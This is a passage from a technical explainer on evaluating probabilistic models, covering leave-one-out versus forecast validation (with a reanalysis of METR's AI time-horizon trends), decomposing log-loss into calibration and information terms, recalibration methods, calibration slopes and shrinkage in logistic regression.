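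| Cherry blossom | 2,345.7 | 2,344.9 | 6 | 2,340.3 |

The total leave-one-out loss is about 5 nats lower than the loss for real forecasts. That need not change a comparison if two models benefit equally, but a flexible curve that fills gaps well can forecast badly. In simulations with six kinds of series, leave-one-out underestimated the forecast loss for every kind except one with no trend and no dependence between neighbouring values. The underestimate was largest for series with a trend.

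Vehtari notes that K-fold cross-validation with joint scoring probably picks better time series models than leave-future-out, even though leave-future-out matches the forecasting task more closely, because the K-fold estimates vary less. The standard error is also less certain for leave-future-out, since each prediction comes from a model fitted to a different amount of data.

### Four trends for AI progress

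METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a time horizon for each system, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR then fits a trend to the horizons, which have been doubling about every four months.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, combined the two steps in one Bayesian model. Each AI system has an ability and each task has a difficulty, as students and questions do in models of exam results. Ability follows a trend over time, with a random deviation for each system. The four trend shapes it compared all had a Brier score of 0.067, and their total leave-one-out losses differed by at most about 6 nats. The table shows when each shape predicts a 50% horizon of a month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

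| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The author adds that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human completion times as known exactly.

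A gap of 6 nats is above the threshold of 4, so under the rule we next check its standard error. But even a clear winner would not show which model's dates are right. Leave-one-out normally removes one result and leaves the same system's other results in the data. Those results determine the system's ability quite well, and the random departures absorb most of the trend's error. The score therefore mainly measures how well the model predicts one more task for a system whose other results are in the data, and the four shapes hardly differ on that.

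Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes would not fit the earlier years. He expected the linear trend and a slightly faster power law to fit best. The author then refitted all four shapes to the full data, and the gap between them shrank to about 3 nats. The longer series also has a kink shortly before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth curve fits well.

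Other replies concerned the horizon at 80% success, where the reanalysis had found METR's figures about ten times too long. The dispute is a version of the known-hospital and new-hospital problem. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, so a system's success rate on a task of average difficulty is higher than its average over all tasks of that length. The reanalysis assumed that METR used the first definition. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the second, and the author withdrew the claim that it was the first. Alex Barry, a statistician working with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis overstated the variation in difficulty because it included tasks for which METR had only guessed the human time.

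A data science student later refitted the model, allowing for errors in the human times and for a trend that could bend once. The fitted bend fell in early 2024, and ability rose more than seven times as fast after it as before. When the student weighted this trend and a straight line to get the best combined predictions, the bent trend got 64% of the weight. The two fitted almost equally well, and the student called the result a lean, not a clear win. The student did settle which distribution suits the human completion times. A Student-t had a total loss of 1,097.5, compared with 1,164.9 for a log-normal and 1,219.3 for a Weibull, which the reanalysis had suggested trying.

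A better test of the trends would fit each shape only to results from older systems, then score its forecasts for the newest ones. The data in the reanalysis end with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so systems released since then could serve as the held-out group. The results would still be grouped by system, and a few dozen systems are too few for a reliable standard error.

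## Finding how much of the loss is miscalibration

Comparing log-losses shows which model predicts better, but not what is wrong with the worse one. Part of a model's loss may come from miscalibration, which an analyst can often repair without refitting the model, for example by changing every forecast of 99% to 90%. Reducing other parts of the loss requires a better model or better predictors, and some loss is unavoidable.

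### Three parts of the expected loss

Take all the cases that get the same forecast S from a model, and let C be the share of them in which the event happens. The model is calibrated if C equals S at every forecast value. Let Q be the true probability of the event given all the predictors, X. Cases with the same S can have different values of Q, because the model compresses many predictors into one number. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected log-loss into three terms:

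expected log-loss = E[KL(C‖S)] + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y | X)

Here Y is the outcome, and E means the average over cases.

The calibration term, E[KL(C‖S)], is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual frequencies and the forecasts. It is zero only if the model is calibrated. I(Y; X | S) is the information about the outcome that the predictors contain but the forecast discards. It equals the average divergence between Q and C. H(Y | X) is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows Q. No model using the same predictors can lower this last term, but adding a predictor, such as a new blood test, might.

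The proof twice applies the earlier split of expected loss into entropy and divergence. Among cases that share a forecast, the true frequency is C, so their expected loss is the calibration term plus the entropy of C. That entropy is also the expected loss from forecasting C for these cases when their true probabilities are Q, so it splits into the other two terms.

Meteorologists have long used a similar formula, whose history Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, outlines. Allan Murphy published it for the Brier score in 1973, and Jochen Bröcker extended it to proper scores in general in 2009:

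expected loss = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

For log-loss, uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate, and resolution is the information that the forecasts carry about the outcomes. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a larger value is worse. This version needs only forecasts and outcomes. Separating discarded information from irreducible loss requires Q, which nobody knows outside simulations, although Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a very flexible model as a stand-in.

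### A calibrated forecaster with the highest loss

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate the terms with two equally common groups of cases. The event happens in 90% of cases in one group and 10% in the other. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in half of all cases. The table adds a forecaster who identifies the groups correctly but gives probabilities that are too extreme, and one who gives the true rates.

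| Forecasts for the two groups | Log-loss | Calibration term | Discarded information | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.145 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |

The exaggerating forecaster has a much lower log-loss than the one who always says 50%, even though the exaggerator is the only one of the three who is miscalibrated. A lower log-loss is therefore no evidence of better calibration. Changing the exaggerator's 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.1 lowers its log-loss by about 0.145 nats and makes its forecasts perfect. Recalibration cannot help the forecaster who always says 50%, because it can only replace every 0.5 with the same other number.

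Real models can also have a higher loss despite being better calibrated. Ferrer and Ramos compared two image classifiers by dividing each one's log-loss by the log-loss of always predicting the base rates. The classifier they had recalibrated scored 0.101. The one they had not recalibrated scored better, at 0.092, even though miscalibration made up a fifth of its loss. They conclude that developers should use calibration measures to find faults but never to rank models.

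Combining models can also lower the loss while making calibration worse. In another example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, two calibrated models each forecast 25% or 75%, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both forecast 25%, always happens when both forecast 75%, and happens half the time when they disagree. The averaged forecasts are miscalibrated, since the true rate is zero when the average is 25%. But their log-loss is 0.490, compared with 0.562 for either model alone. Recalibrating them would lower the loss by another 0.144.

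### Estimating the calibration term

Ferrer and Ramos define calibration loss as the amount by which recalibration lowers the loss on held-out data. To estimate it, the analyst

1. computes the model's log-loss on held-out cases;
2. divides these cases into folds;
3. for each fold, fits a recalibration function to the forecasts and outcomes in the other folds;
4. applies that function to the forecasts in the fold left out; and
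5. subtracts the log-loss of all the recalibrated forecasts from the log-loss in step 1.

For yes/no events, the usual function is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling. It replaces the log-odds η of each forecast with a + cη, where a and c are the values that minimise log-loss. Fixing a at zero gives temperature scaling. These functions change the forecasts without merging any of them, so they discard no information. Plaud and colleagues note that any expected gain from temperature scaling must therefore come from the calibration term. But temperature scaling cannot repair forecasts made for the wrong base rate, and Ferrer and Ramos found that it missed much of the resulting miscalibration.

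An analyst could also estimate C and average its divergence from the forecasts, but the result depends heavily on how good the estimate is. Ferrer and Ramos simulated 20,000 forecasts from an overconfident model and estimated C by sorting the forecasts into bins. With that estimate, the terms of the decomposition added up to more than twice the model's actual log-loss. The drop in held-out log-loss after recalibration is easier to interpret, because it is the improvement the analyst would get by using that recalibration function.

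The table shows three of the systems they examined. It gives each log-loss as a multiple of the loss from forecasting the base rate. The last column is the expected calibration error, which the next subsection explains.

| System | Loss before | Loss after | Share removed | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech system, FVCAUS data | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-2 on a sentiment task, with four examples | 1.073 | 0.404 | 62.4% | 34.8% |
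| Speech system, SITW data | 0.189 | 0.158 | 16.7% | 0.2% |

Before recalibration, two of these systems did worse than forecasting the base rate. Their outputs contained a lot of information, but their probabilities were badly miscalibrated.

A calibration loss can also be negative, because fitting a and c to m cases adds about 1/m nats to the expected loss, by the k/(2n) rule. Recalibrating on 100 cases therefore lowers the expected loss only if it recovers more than about 0.01 nats. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested recalibration on simulated patients with known true risks. Error was the average distance between each predicted risk and a smoothed curve of the true risk. TabPFN-3.5, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, had an error of 1.5 percentage points after learning from 500 patients.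 Logistic recalibration on another 100 patients raised it to 3.5 points. Recalibrating on 500 patients gave large gains only for poorly calibrated models, such as a logistic regression fitted to 200 patients with a 3% event rate, whose error fell from 1.9 points to 0.8.

### Reliability diagrams, isotonic regression and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate forecasts that were too high. Unlike a single number, the diagram shows which ranges of forecasts are miscalibrated, but its shape depends on the choice of bins. A bin with 20 cases can easily be ten percentage points off the diagonal by chance.

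Isotonic regression doesn't require choosing bins. It sorts the cases by forecast and pools neighbouring cases until the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The fitted frequencies give the lowest possible loss on those cases without reversing their order, and Ferrer and Ramos point out that the same frequencies do so under every proper score.

This flexibility makes isotonic regression unreliable in small samples. In the week of rain forecasts, the two dry days had the two lowest forecasts, so isotonic regression assigns 0% to those days and 100% to the three wet ones. The log-loss falls from 0.392 to zero, so the entire loss counts as miscalibration. If it then rained on a day with a 10% forecast, the recalibrated forecast of 0% would give an infinite loss.

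Recalibrating on separate data does not fully solve this. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted four models to data on German loan applicants, recalibrated them by isotonic regression on separate cases, and scored them on a third group. The table gives the average log-losses over 100 random splits.

| Model | Before | After | Calibration loss | Direct estimate of the calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
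| Logistic regression | 0.565 | 0.640 | −0.075 | 0.033 |
| Random forest | 0.501 | 0.549 | −0.048 | 0.040 |
| Average of the two | 0.496 | 0.601 | −0.105 | 0.028 |
| Second model fitted to both outputs | 0.504 | 0.589 | −0.085 | 0.021 |

The direct estimates suggest that recalibration could lower the loss by 0.02 to 0.04 nats, but in practice it raised every model's average loss. The Brier scores hardly changed (the largest increase was 0.006), so the higher loss probably came from a few forecasts that isotonic regression had pushed close to 0 or 1. On one split, recalibration lowered the logistic regression's loss from 0.73 to 0.55, so an analyst who tried only that split would have wrongly concluded that recalibration helps.

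Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the reliability diagram into one number. For each bin, the analyst takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. ECE is very common in machine learning, and it has several faults:

- Errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose half the cases in a bin have a forecast of 52% and a true rate of 58%, and the other half have a forecast of 58% and a true rate of 52%. The bin's gap is zero, although every forecast in it is wrong.
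- Chance gaps never cancel, because ECE takes absolute values. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 500 cases, with forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, has an ECE of about 0.045 on average. The distance from a smoothed curve is also too high on average when analysts estimate the curve from outcomes, and *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) proposes corrections.
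- A gap counts the same at any probability. Forecasting 1% for an event with a true rate of 0.1% creates a gap of 0.009 and nearly doubles the expected log-loss, from 0.008 to 0.015. Forecasting 50.9% when the true rate is 50% creates the same gap but adds only 0.0002.

The last fault may explain why the SITW speech system had an ECE of only 0.2%, although recalibration removed a sixth of its log-loss.

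A low calibration error can also come with a large loss of information. Resin used the Brier score to re-examine several ways of recalibrating seven image classifiers. One method, which an earlier paper had praised for its low calibration error, sorts each class's probabilities into bins and doesn't make them add up to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it cut the calibration term from 0.063 to 0.009 (Brier scores and their calibration terms are multiplied by 100 here), but it raised the total Brier score from 0.78 to 1.83 and lowered accuracy from 95% to 89%. A smoothed isotonic regression whose probabilities did add up to 1 had a calibration term of 0.047 and the best total score, 0.76.

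### Calibration on the fitted data

A model can look perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit it, whatever its quality. Logistic recalibration gives two useful numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope, which are the best-fitting values of a and c. A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too cautious. For the forecaster who said 0.99 and 0.01 when the truth was 0.9 and 0.1, the intercept is 0 and the slope is ln 9 / ln 99, or 0.48.

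Logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood always has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on its own fitting data. Let pᵢ be the fitted probability for case i, yᵢ its outcome and xᵢⱼ its value for predictor j. At the minimum of the log-loss, the derivative for each coefficient is zero, which gives the score equations (the name has nothing to do with scoring rules):

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 and Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0 for every predictor j

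The equation for the intercept means that the average forecast equals the observed frequency of the event. Multiplying each of the equations by its coefficient and adding them up gives

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ηᵢ = 0

where ηᵢ is the fitted log-odds. To find the calibration intercept and slope, the analyst fits a second logistic regression with ηᵢ as its only predictor. The score equations for that regression are the first and last equations above, and they hold when a = 0 and c = 1. Log-loss has a single minimum here, so no other values fit as well.

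A shorter argument is that any recalibrated version a + cη is another logistic regression on the same predictors, so its in-sample loss can't be lower than that of the maximum likelihood fit.

The proof holds even if the predictors are useless. A logistic regression on ten columns of random numbers has a calibration slope of exactly 1 on its fitting data and about 0 on new data. A slope of 1 does not guarantee calibration at every forecast value, because the reliability diagram can still curve if the model lacks a term it needs.

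Neural networks have shown a similar pattern. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found that networks were often very well calibrated on their training data throughout training, and that the gap between their training and test calibration errors was no larger than the gap in performance. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reported that with the Muon optimiser, calibration error fell almost to zero on the training data but stayed high on the test data. A well-fitted network can become overconfident about test images that it gets wrong.

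### Why the held-out slope falls below 1

Each estimated coefficient is the true one plus some error. On new cases the errors spread the forecasts further apart without any matching differences in the outcomes, so the forecasts are too extreme. If V is the variance of the true log-odds across cases and N is the variance that the coefficient errors add, then

held-out slope ≈ V / (V + N)

N is roughly proportional to the number of coefficients per observation, so the slope falls as that ratio rises. It falls further when the predictors are weak, because V is then small.

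Neither V nor N is directly observable, but a common approximation estimates the slope from the fit itself. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, write it as

held-out slope ≈ 1 − k/LR

Here k is the number of coefficients, excluding the intercept, and LR is twice the amount by which the model lowers the total in-sample loss compared with forecasting the base rate.

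The model with 20 parameters and 800 fitted observations had a total in-sample loss of 480 nats. The base rate is 37%, so the base-rate forecast has a total loss of 527 nats. LR is twice the difference, or about 94. The model has 19 coefficients besides the intercept, so the expected slope is 1 − 19/94, or 0.80.

Correcting the slope removes only part of the loss that estimation adds. It reduces the average squared error of the log-odds from N to N × V/(V + N), so the share of the added loss it removes is one minus the slope. The table applies these approximations to the same model at three sample sizes.

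| Fitted observations | Expected held-out slope | Loss added by estimating the parameters | Part that correcting the slope recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| 800 | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0.0024 |
| 1,800 | 0.90 | 0.0056 | 0.0005 |

A calibration slope of 0.80 adds only 0.0024 nats per case to the loss here. Almost all the rest of the added loss comes from weighting the predictors wrongly, which recalibration cannot fix. With 200 observations, the approximations are rough, but miscalibration accounts for about half the added loss.

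People planning medical prediction models commonly aim for a slope of 0.9, and a widely used 2019 sample-size formula comes from solving the approximation for n. Pate and colleagues tested the formula in about 12,000 simulated scenarios, refitting the model 250 times in each. They also tested a method that finds the sample size by simulation. The table gives the median across scenarios of the average slope, grouped by how well the model could discriminate with unlimited data.

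| c statistic | Slope with the formula's sample size | Slope with the simulated sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.935 | 0.902 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.890 | 0.901 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.843 | 0.900 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.815 | 0.901 |

The formula gives too small a sample size for models that discriminate well. Its derivation assumes that p(1 − p) is similar for all patients, but such a model gives some patients probabilities near 0 or 1. Park and Lee (2026) report in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* that maximum likelihood also systematically exaggerates the coefficients when there are many predictors per patient.

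Smaller samples give worse slopes. In Ebrahim's simulations with 200 patients and a 10% event rate, a lightly penalised logistic regression had a median slope between 0.72 and 0.75. With a 3% event rate, the median fell to 0.53 in the simplest scenario.

Individual models can have slopes far from the target even when the average slope meets it. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated models with a c statistic of 0.7 for an event with a 10% rate, using enough patients for a median slope of 0.9. The slope was between 0.85 and 1.15 in 73% of the fitted models with 12 predictors, but in only 54% of those with four. Models with fewer predictors need fewer patients to reach the average target, so chance affects each fit more. Getting 80% of the four-predictor models into that range took 2.7 times as many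 patients.

Without new data, an analyst can estimate the slope by bootstrapping. The analyst refits the model to samples drawn with replacement from the original data, then averages the slopes of the refitted models on the original data. Pate and colleagues found a median bias of 0.007 for this method, compared with 0.032 for 1 − k/LR. But a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the patients, and the data used to test the refitted model include those same patients. Park and Lee prove that this can leave a bias that more resampling does not remove. For balanced outcomes and predictors that carry no information, the bootstrap slope is close to 0.5 when there are few predictors per patient, although the true slope is 0. This is compatible with the small median bias because Pate and colleagues also found that the bootstrap did badly when the true slope was below 0.3, and they removed the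 noisiest scenarios.

### What priors and posterior averaging change

A Bayesian model can correct the slope before any new data arrive. Suppose the 19 predictors are independent and on the same scale, and each coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero. If the prior's variance matches the actual spread of the true coefficients, the posterior means are about V/(V + N) times the maximum-likelihood estimates. This factor is 0.80, the correction needed for the held-out slope, so the new slope is close to 1. A prior with half the right standard deviation multiplies the estimates by about 0.50 and gives a held-out slope of about 1.6, so the forecasts are too cautious.

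If the true parameters were drawn from the prior, the posterior predictive probabilities would be calibrated on average over data sets, because each would be the correct probability given everything the analyst had seen. Real parameters aren't drawn from anyone's prior, so calibration isn't guaranteed, which is a reason to choose priors carefully.

Averaging over the posterior draws pulls the probabilities towards 50%, as in the earlier example with three draws, but by much less than the prior does. If the log-odds for a case have posterior variance v, averaging divides them by about √(1 + πv/8). For the model fitted to 800 observations with a flat prior, v is about 0.12 for a typical case, so averaging shrinks the log-odds by about 2%, whereas the slope implies they should shrink by 20%. The flat prior doesn't shrink exaggerated estimates because it treats enormous coefficients as just as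 plausible as small ones.

Shrinkage also changes the in-sample slope. If an analyst multiplies every coefficient by 0.80, the slope on the fitted data becomes 1/0.80, or 1.25. Someone who checked calibration only on those data would conclude that the forecasts were too cautious and undo the shrinkage.

Non-Bayesian methods shrink coefficients by penalizing large ones (ridge and lasso regression) or by multiplying them all by an estimated factor. In a 2021 simulation study, *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, median held-out slopes were closer to 1 with these methods than with plain maximum likelihood. But Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) stress in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* that the amount of shrinkage must be estimated from the same small data set as the coefficients, so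 it can be badly wrong when shrinkage is most needed.

Pate and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the estimated shrinkage was negatively correlated with the shrinkage the model needed. When chance makes the predictions look stronger than they are, LR is large and 1 − k/LR is close to 1, so the formula gives little shrinkage for a model that needs a lot. A prior based on earlier studies avoids this problem because its width does not depend on the current sample.
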